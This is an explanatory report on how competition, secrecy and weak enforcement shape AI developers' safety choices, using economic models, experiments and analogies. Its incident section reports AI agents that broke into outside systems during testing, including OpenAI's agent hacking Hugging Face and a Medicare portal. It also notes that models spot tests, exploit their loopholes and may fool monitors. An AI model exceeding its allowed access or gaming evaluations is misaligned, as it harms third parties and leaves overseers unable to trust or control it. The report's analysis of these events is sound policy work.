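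If the chance of a flaw is below 50%, an early release is profitable on average even in the first period. Even a cartel would then release early, so any haste comes from external harm and not from competition. The 50% threshold is very high for a commercial product, and it follows from the low liability. If an unsafe system cost a firm nine times a period's profit, an untested release would lose money on average in the first period once the chance of a flaw exceeded 10%.

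The hopeful half of the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and stop the harm, so its rival learns from the accident in time. That assumption may not hold for the worst risks. If the harm were irreversible, learning from it would be worth much less. The model also leaves out how much firms spend on making their systems safe, so it covers only the part of underprovision that comes from releasing too soon.

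### Businesses that compete on safety

In Tsoy's model, travel agencies run chatbots on one provider's language model. The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit because they take customers from one another. Extra safety training lowers the average cost of a chatbot's mistakes per booking, so an agency can profitably sell more. Some of its new customers come from other agencies, and it counts them as a gain even though the industry as a whole has not gained them.

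The effect can be large. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the remaining cost of mistakes. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency would aim for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry. With two agencies, the ratio would be about 1.15.

More competition does not always increase safety, though. An agency with four rivals sells less than an agency with one, so it has fewer bookings to spread the cost of training across. In the same example, each agency's target is about 17% lower with five agencies than with two. The target still exceeds the industry's ideal because that ideal falls even faster. The provider's own training benefits every agency, so the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers. Tsoy finds that adding firms tends to reduce total safety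 investment when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

The provider may still invest too little, because it gains from a safer model only through its fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and has half the bargaining power, so it captures half of the gain. If it also needs four times as much data to double the effect of its training, it will collect only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own. The agencies would all be better off if they all paid for more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

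A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in the provider's position, so the encouraging result applies mainly to its customers. That result also covers only everyday errors, which become predictably rarer as developers add training data, and not catastrophes. Investing more than would maximise industry profit does not guarantee adequate safety. The paper's main measure of welfare adds consumers' gains from buying the product to the industry's profits but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

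### How people play a race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave when speed and safety conflict. In the online game that they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each participant played a company racing against one other participant. Their main analysis covers 338 people. The game worked as follows:

1. In every round, both players chose a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and also paid more immediately.
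2. After the fifth round, and after every later round, the game had a 20% chance of ending.
3. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they shared the prize.
4. A winner who had taken unsafe steps might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was proportional to the share of steps that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

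Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by which one of six gambles they chose, to predict how often they would play unsafely.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe step 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The figure was 64.0% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later because early results differed from their model's predictions. In a simple comparison of averages, the 10% group differs significantly from each of the others, but the researchers had not originally planned this comparison. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for participants' characteristics.

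The rules of the game help explain why even a 90% maximum did not deter people. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game against somebody who always plays safe, a single unsafe step is therefore enough to win outright. It brings a 10% risk of losing everything, but raises the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that participants copied their opponents. If a participant had just played safe and the race was roughly level, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

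The evidence that people took more risk when they were behind is weaker, although this finding comes first in the paper's title. In the full analysis, the effect applies to rounds that followed a safe choice by both players. It was statistically significant when the analysis included participants' first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it excluded them (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the regression, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, though not significantly so. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, the results for both copying and falling behind narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

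Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks with a rival than without one. An unsafe step lowered the opponent's pay for that round and could make the opponent lose the prize, but only the player who took the step could suffer a setback from it. The study therefore does not test whether people race when others would bear the harm from an accident. It adds to the theory some evidence that one competitor's risk-taking spreads to the next. The same tendency would spread restraint if the first mover played safe.

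### Protein structures

Field studies can show what competition does when careers or lives are at stake. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first scientists to publish a structure get most of the credit for it. Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective measures of quality, such as how well the proposed structure fits the experimental data.

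Hill and Stein reasoned that the most promising structures would attract the most competitors, and that scientists working on them would rush to finish first. In their data, structures that looked more important in advance did draw more competition, and they were completed faster and were of lower quality.

Important proteins might be harder to study, so the two economists also looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a structure's importance and its quality was weaker among these scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been equally strong in both groups.

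### Hospitals

Evidence from the English health service suggests that competition can improve safety. In 2006, the government introduced reforms that encouraged hospitals to compete for patients. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could not compete on price. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals in areas with more and less scope for competition, before and after the reforms. They found that competition reduced patients' risk of death and shortened their stays without raising the cost of treatment.

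An earlier reform had the opposite effect on deaths. In the 1990s, public bodies bought care from competing hospitals and could bargain over the price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition reduced their waiting times, which buyers could see. But more of their heart-attack patients died, and hospitals' death rates were not public at the time. The economists concluded that hospitals had cut the aspects of quality that buyers could not observe in order to improve the ones they could.

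Heart-attack patients rarely choose where an ambulance takes them, so their death rates reflect competition only indirectly, through how well a hospital is run. By the late 2000s, patients and their doctors had more information about quality and hospitals could no longer compete on price, so comparing the two reforms cannot show which change mattered more. AI developers set their own prices, so in that respect they are more like the hospitals of the 1990s.

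### What separates the cases

As a simple rule, competition helps safety when buyers can see quality and firms are not racing to be first. The cases fit this rule fairly well.

| Case | Could buyers see quality? | Was being first the prize? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | No | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Waiting times, but not death rates | No | Shorter waits, more deaths |
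| Protein structures | Yes, once deposited | Yes | Faster work of lower quality |
| Travel agencies in Tsoy's model | Mistakes cost the agency money | No | More safety than maximises industry profit |
| Firms in Choi and colleagues' first example | No | Yes | Release too early |
| Firms in their second example | No | Only slightly | Each waits for the other |

Competition can lower quality even when quality is visible. Anyone could look up how good a protein structure was, but the scientist who finished second with a better one had already lost most of the credit. Competition can also lower quality without a race to finish first, as in the hospitals of the 1990s, where deaths rose although nobody was competing to treat a patient first.

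The rule does not fit the last row, where buyers cannot see quality in advance and competition still makes firms slower to release. Firms wait in that case because they can learn from a rival that takes the risk first. This requires a small first-mover advantage, so the row supports the half of the rule about speed.

The rule also doesn't account for who gets hurt. Patients have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous hospital because they are the ones at risk, but an AI developer's customers could know how useful a model was to cybercriminals and buy it anyway. Competition for customers improves safety only to the extent that customers care about the people at risk or have to pay for the harm.

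How much frontier developers gain by being first is still disputed. Besides the nuisance of switching assistants, Choi and colleagues give two reasons to expect a large advantage: early users supply data that improve the model, and a developer can use a better model to write the code for the next one. But they also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may be weaker when rivals can get similar data, or when more data soon stops improving the model.

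Competition may also affect different kinds of safety differently within the same company. A business customer soon notices if a chatbot invents refund policies, and can switch to another developer. It is much less likely to notice that a developer has shortened its tests for rare but dangerous behaviour. A developer under competitive pressure could therefore move safety staff from testing for dangerous behaviour to fixing errors that customers notice, much as the hospitals of the 1990s shortened their waiting lists while more of their heart-attack patients died.

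## What do developers know that outsiders do not, and why does it matter?

Customers see a developer's finished model but not how it was tested, and they lack most of the other facts they need to judge whether the developer has taken enough care.

### What stays inside the company

| What a developer can see | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|
| Models that its staff use but the public cannot | Occasional remarks about how staff use them |
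| How it trained a model, and on what data | A general description |
| All its test results | Selected scores, often without enough detail to repeat the test |
| How much staff and computing time it devotes to safety | A rough figure, if any |
| Near misses, in which something went wrong but did little harm | Cases that the company reports or somebody else notices |

Unreleased models matter because developers increasingly use them to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about this work, including how long a model runs without anyone steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have checked if the model can fool the systems that monitor it. Developers have no standard procedure for reporting any of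 this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier study of how to govern internal use, acknowledges a "significant information gap" about what companies do.

A model that only staff can use may still affect everyone else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use comes before public release, so a company's private choices shape the products its customers get later. Charnock and colleagues add that a faulty or compromised model could put security holes into code or corrupt its successor's training data. Someone who tested only the successor might find the damage but could not trace its cause.

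Developers have disclosed some facts. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. The company also said that its staff had used the model widely in the later stages of development, and that the model had raised their productivity fourfold on average. OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Outsiders can tell from these statements that staff relied on the models, but not how carefully anyone checked the models' work.

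Figures for the resources developers put into safety are just as vague. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026 that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now goes into improving alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That could be 11% or 15%, and outsiders cannot check which work OpenAI counts as alignment.

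Near misses often come to light only after something worse has happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that, according to three sources, OpenAI's technology had shown signs of strange behaviour before the break-in. The reporters could not establish whether those episodes were connected to it. OpenAI said their report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

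### How openness has changed

Since 2023, researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from the data they used to the way they handle misuse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024.

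IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy.

Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often described their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters because a model that saw the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

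The scores of 58 and 40.69 are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the 100 indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the highest.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and they tended to score considerably higher than the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the researchers had to compile from what they could find. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the scores also describe models that newer ones have since overtaken, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The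 scores measure openness, not safety, so a company could get credit for describing a poor safety programme in full.

### Who found out first in 2026

Several developers' agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026 while the developers were training or testing them. The three best-documented cases involved OpenAI:

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal | German programming wiki |
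|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | About two months, including June |
| Did the affected organisation notice? | Yes, within days | No | Yes, by June |
| When OpenAI learned of it | After 16 July | By 12 August | OpenAI did not say |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July | 24 September | By early September |

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Two people familiar with the matter told Satter and colleagues that OpenAI realised only after this announcement that the agent was its own. The two companies first spoke about the breach on or around 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

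In the Australian case, OpenAI found out first. Its agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

1. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach internally by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened.
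2. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, about four weeks later. It used an address for security tips from the public.
3. The agency's staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.
4. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay after 10 September.

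Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anybody. He apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even with only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

OpenAI's silence is hardest to explain in the case of the German wiki, a largely dormant site that its agents had used without permission. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them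 said the company had refused to answer. OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when it received it.

The Russian news site The Insider reports in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests in May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an incident in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

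Delays of months look long, but we can't infer the typical delay from these cases because they include only incidents that came to light. The cases also don't establish that fear of rivals kept any of the companies quiet. Kwon attributed the silence to caution about incomplete facts, and a monopolist might be just as reluctant to report an embarrassing mistake.

### Access without knowledge

A developer does not always know what its models have done. OpenAI learned that its own agent had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the attack, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the Australian breach for up to eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI's advantage over outsiders was that it had the records and could search them.

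OpenAI found the Australian case in a review it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age reported that by early October the review covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents that affected them. No outsider could have done this work, whatever its budget, because only OpenAI had the data.

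Outsiders sometimes hold part of the evidence about an incident while the developer holds the rest. Hugging Face could see the intruder but did not know whose agent it was. Nolan describes how the Nightingale collective, the researchers who studied the German wiki, linked the activity there to OpenAI partly through the account names. They also saw that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI web addresses. They inferred that staff had probably found out and shut the agents down, but only OpenAI could confirm it. In the Australian case, outsiders lacked even this partial evidence, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

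Developers can also be wrong about a model they have tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they exploit loopholes in tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability and honestly report finding none. Companies can also overlook faults in their own defences. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents internally. He found several new vulnerabilities.

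How much a developer knows depends partly on how much it spends on finding out, so monitoring is a kind of safety that a company can underprovide. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. This monitoring had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. One quick warning is weak evidence, but it suggests OpenAI could have discovered the June breach much sooner if it had watched its agents more closely.

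When a company says it has found nothing, it also matters how hard it looked. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government systems. That is more reassuring than a bare denial, but outsiders cannot repeat the search.

### Akerlof's argument

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of what they are selling and buyers do not. The following made-up numbers apply his reasoning to safety:

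| | Safe product | Less safe product |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer | 100 | 60 |
| Cost to make | 50 | 20 |
| Total gain from a sale | 50 | 40 |

If buyers could tell the products apart, they would pay up to 40 more for the safe one, which costs 30 more to make. A company that charged 35 more for it would earn 5 more per sale, and each customer would be 5 better off.

Now suppose that buyers cannot tell the products apart, so both must sell at the same price. If half the products on sale were safe, buyers would pay up to 80, the average of 100 and 60. At that price, a maker of the safe product would earn 30 per sale and a maker of the less safe one would earn 60, so companies making the safe product would do better by switching. As they switched, buyers would come to expect less and the price would fall to 60. Eventually nobody would make the safe product, and each sale would produce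 a total gain of 40 instead of 50.

The problem in this example arises even if nobody lies. Buyers correctly expect a less safe product and pay what it is worth to them. A company could promise a safer product, but any other company could make the same promise, so buyers would have no reason to pay extra for it.

A company that still made the safe product would earn 10 per sale while its rivals earned 40. It would have less money for its next product, and it would have to leave the market if its costs rose above 60. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of worse performers to join or stay in a market when outsiders cannot tell them from better ones. In Akerlof's example, owners of good used cars keep them because buyers will pay only for average quality, so the cars left on sale are mostly bad, or "lemons".

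Perfect labels would solve this problem for buyers but not for third parties. Suppose that even the safe product causes an average of 25 in harm to strangers, and that its maker could prevent all of it by spending another 10. That would be worth doing, but the product would still be worth only 100 to a selfish buyer, so nobody would pay the extra 10, even if a label gave the exact amount of harm.

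Akerlof's argument is weaker when buyers soon discover the quality of what they have bought. It therefore applies less to a chatbot's everyday errors, which business customers notice quickly, than to rare disasters, which they may learn about only after the harm is done.

### Why don't safe companies prove it?

A company with a safe product can escape Akerlof's market by proving that the product is safe. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) argued that buyers will take silence as bad news, so even companies with mediocre products will disclose.

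Suppose ten companies sell products worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each can prove its product's worth at no cost. If all stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 55. The five companies with products worth 60 or more would do better by providing proof. Buyers would then know that a silent company's product was worth at most 50, and would pay only 30, the average of the remaining five. The companies at 40 and 50 would then disclose, followed by the one at 30 and then the one at 20. The last company could stay silent, but buyers would know its product was worth 10.

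By the same reasoning, proof of safety restores the market for safe products. A company that can prove its product is safe can sell it for up to 100 and earn 50, which is more than the 40 it would earn from the less safe one. It would make the safe product even if no law required it.

If Grossman and Milgrom's argument held well for AI models, we would expect companies to disclose almost everything buyers cared about. Yet the leading developers score in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid very low rankings but have no incentive to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, which would fit the argument, but we cannot tell from the index whether customers caused the difference.

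The example assumes that buyers can check what companies disclose, so companies can stay silent but cannot lie. In practice, buyers can rarely check a developer's safety claims. They cannot rerun the tests without the details, and even an honest result may be weak evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. If the maker of a less safe product can report equally impressive results, buyers will ignore both companies' claims and the price will return to 60. Outside auditors could help only if buyers had reason to trust them.

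The information a developer shares to prove its safety claims can also help rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, an unannounced training run or a new way of using AI in its work. They also think that news that one developer is shifting computing power to internal research could lead others to speed up, so openness about safety could intensify a race.

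Suppose that proving a product is safe costs a company *c* in secrets lost to competitors. Making the safe product and proving it now earns 50 − *c*, while the less safe one still earns 40. If *c* is more than 10, the company will make the less safe product. Yet a company that already had a safe product would prove it as long as *c* was below 40, because proof would raise its price from 60 to 100. Secrecy may therefore reduce safety mainly when a company decides how much safety to build in, rather than when it decides what to publish.

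Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these costs by publishing summaries, delaying the release of sensitive details, or giving those details only to regulators and trusted third parties. A confidential report could help a regulator spot a danger. But customers who never see the report cannot use it to decide which product is worth paying more for, so it would do little to fix Akerlof's market unless the recipient published a verdict that customers believed.

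Silence is also hard to interpret when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose that products are equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and that only half of the companies have tested theirs. Companies that find their product is worth 100 prove it to buyers, and the rest stay silent. Two-thirds of the silent companies have not tested, and their products are worth 80 on average. The other third know that theirs are worth 60. Because buyers can't tell the two groups apart, they will pay about 73 for any silent company's product. A company with bad results therefore gets 13 more than the 60 it would get if buyers knew that every company had tested.

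The 2026 incidents make this kind of hiding easier to imagine. OpenAI did not know about the Australian breach for weeks, so an outsider who hears nothing from a developer cannot tell whether it has had no incidents, has not found them yet or has decided not to mention them. Outsiders also lack an agreed list of what developers should report. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training and testing. Without such a standard, silence about an incident is not obviously a bad sign.

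Grossman and Milgrom's argument also assumes that buyers will pay more for a product when they learn good news about it. Proof that a model was useless to criminals would be good news mainly for the criminals' potential victims, most of whom are not the developer's customers. The developer would therefore have little commercial reason to provide such proof, even if it were cheap and convincing.

### Why a company might choose not to test

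If bad test results can hurt a company, it may prefer not to test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would do 200 in harm to strangers. A test that costs 5 would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it would cost 60. If the company knows about the flaw and releases the model anyway, a court will make it pay for all the harm. If it did not know, victims will find it harder to prove fault, and the company can expect to pay only 20.

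| | Release without testing | Test, and fix any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of test | 0 | 5 |
| Expected cost of fixing | 0 | 12 |
| Expected harm to strangers | 40 | 0 |
| **Total cost to society** | **40** | **17** |
| **Cost to the company** | **4** | **17** |

Testing would save society 23 but cost the company an extra 13. Making the test free would not change the company's decision, because the expected cost of fixing the flaw would still be 12. The company avoids testing because once it knows about the flaw, it must either spend 60 to fix it or risk paying 200. It would test if it expected to pay more than 85 for a flaw it had missed.

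Courts can hold companies responsible for what they should have known as well as what they did know, which gives them less reason to stay ignorant. This works only if a court can tell which tests a careful developer would have run, which is difficult when testing methods are new and keep changing. A duty to report incidents could also encourage ignorance if it applied only to incidents a company had discovered, because a company that monitored its agents less would have less to report.

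Even a rule that made companies publish all their test results could discourage testing. In the example where only half the companies had tested, a company that ran a test had an even chance of good news, which would raise its price from 73 to 100. It could hide bad news and still charge 73, so testing raised its price by about 13 on average. If it had to publish every result, it would get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. Buyers would pay the same 80 for a product they knew nobody had tested, so the company would have no reason to pay for a test that did not help it improve the product. A disclosure rule avoids this problem if it also requires the tests.

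Developers have reasons to look for problems. Tests help them fix errors that would annoy customers, and many of their staff care about preventing harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches of their old records are also evidence that companies don't always prefer ignorance, since OpenAI's search found incidents that led to apologies and a government investigation. But both companies began these searches after the Hugging Face breach became public. By then, journalists and politicians were asking what else had happened, and a developer that had not looked would have had no good answer.

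## Why are promises that cost a lead hard to enforce?

A developer that promises to publish a safety report gives up some staff time and perhaps a few secrets, but one that promises to hold back a dangerous model can lose its lead. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

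### Why a costly promise is cheap to make

Suppose a developer promises to be careful whenever tests show that a model is dangerous, and the goodwill this earns is worth 5. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a result. If it happens, being careful will mean giving up 24.6, the amount a developer in the earlier two-developer example gives up by not racing ahead of a careful rival. The expected loss is about 2.5, which is less than 5, so the promise is worth making.

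Once the tests show danger, the developer has already gained the goodwill from its promise, and keeping the promise means losing the full 24.6. It now does better by breaking the promise, unless it would lose even more by doing so. Economists call this time inconsistency: a plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A promise to publish a report is less vulnerable, because publishing is about as burdensome when the report is due as it seemed at the start.

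The dangerous model is also likely to be the most valuable one. A model that finds security holes earlier models missed is probably better at ordinary programming too, so customers will want it most just when the developer has promised not to release it.

A developer can usually rewrite a promise it made on its own, and sometimes it should. Tests may have improved, or the danger may have turned out smaller than people feared. A delay that prevents little harm is wasteful by Shavell's benchmark. But a developer that only wants to keep its lead can give the same reasons, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they are true.

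### Who could punish a broken promise?

Breaking a promise costs a developer something only if somebody notices and is willing to act.

| | What they can see | What they could lose by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Board | What managers report, and whatever else it asks for | The company's lead |
| Staff | Much of the daily work | Pay, shares and influence |
| Customers | The finished product | The use of a product they like |
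| Investors | Public filings and financial results | Part of the value of their shares |
| Industry body | What its members share | Members and their fees |
| Consumer-protection agency | Public claims, and documents it can demand | Staff time and political support |
| Rivals | Releases, published results and rumours | The profit from a calmer race |

A board can stop a release, but its directors have legal duties to the company, which could lose its lead. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these duties among the legal risks for companies that consider slowing down together. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. This makes a costly delay easier to defend but doesn't require one.

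Staff are often the first to know about a breach. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, recounts that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Such a resignation can embarrass a company, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next breach.

Recruits give up less than staff, because they can choose another employer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger worries that some recruits may name a practice only to fit in. Recruits also know less than staff about whether a company follows the practice.

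Customers may prefer that a company break its promise, since they get a better model sooner. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, arguing that it would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

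Investors can sue a company that misleads them, which makes its statements to them more believable than a blog post. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a training delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. When breaking a promise wins customers, it makes investors richer, so they have little reason to complain.

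An industry body could expose or expel a company that breaks its rules. The main one in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members share safety information through it voluntarily, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports finding few public details of how they do so. But a member that expected a penalty could share less or leave. Some industry bodies in other fields have legal powers that make leaving harder.

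In September 2026, several leading AI companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding". But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company that advertised a safeguard and secretly dropped it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC might be able to punish a company that publicly signs a commitment like the accord and then fails to honour it.

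The Cato Institute also finds large gaps in the accord, which does not say who decides whether a company's controls are "robust" or what the penalty would be if they are not, and does not bind companies that never signed. The ban on deception does not cover a developer that announces a weaker policy before acting on it. Strict enforcement might even lead companies to promise less, so that they have fewer promises to break. But the ban on unfair practices does not depend on a promise, so the FTC could try to use it against dangerously weak safeguards even if a company had made no false claims about them.

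The FTC can also demand documents and testimony from a company's executives. According to Baker Botts, the agency is investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices and will probably make such demands. Unlike a customer or an investor, it loses no sales by acting, but its leaders serve an administration that opposes sweeping AI legislation and wants American companies to stay ahead.

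### What if the developers keep competing?

Rivals can punish a breach by going fast themselves. The two-developer example had only one race, which ended before anybody could retaliate. Suppose instead that the same two developers compete for a new prize every period. Each is careful as long as the other is, but if one goes fast, the other goes fast in every later period.

Each developer earns 49 per period if both are careful and 46 if both are fast. A developer that goes fast alone earns 73.6. A developer that breaks its promise to be careful therefore gains 24.6 (73.6 − 49) in that period and loses 3 (49 − 46) in every later period, when both are fast.

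Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Let *δ* be the value it puts on next period's profit as a share of this period's, so that if *δ* is 0.9, earning 100 next period is as good as earning 90 now. Losing 3 in every later period is then as bad as losing this amount today:

3*δ* + 3*δ*² + 3*δ*³ + … = 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Care lasts if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 24.6. Solving 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 24.6 gives

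*δ* ≥ 24.6/27.6, or about 0.89.

If the rival takes longer to notice a breach, the developer collects the extra 24.6 in more than one period. For a breach that stays hidden for *k* periods, the total gain is 24.6(1 − *δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*) and the later loss is 3*δ*ᵏ/(1 − *δ*). Care then lasts only if *δ*ᵏ is at least 24.6/27.6.

| Periods before the rival responds | Lowest *δ* at which care lasts | Highest yearly discount rate, if a period is a year |
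|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 3% |

A discount rate of 12% means a developer would accept 100 now in place of 112 next year. Companies in a fast-moving industry may well be less patient, but they may also notice a breach in much less than a year. With the same yearly profits, a developer that discounts the future at 20% a year would keep its promise if its rival could respond within about seven and a half months.

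Retaliation is a weak threat here because a race lowers each developer's earnings by only 3 per period. A rival cannot impose a larger loss, since a developer that goes fast earns at least 46 whatever the other does. The threat would be stronger if an accident cost the winner 100 instead of 40. Each developer would then earn 47.5 when both were careful, 64 when it alone was fast and 40 when both were fast, so care would last if *δ* were at least 0.69. Making developers pay more for accidents can therefore help them keep their promises even when the payment is too small to stop a one-off race.

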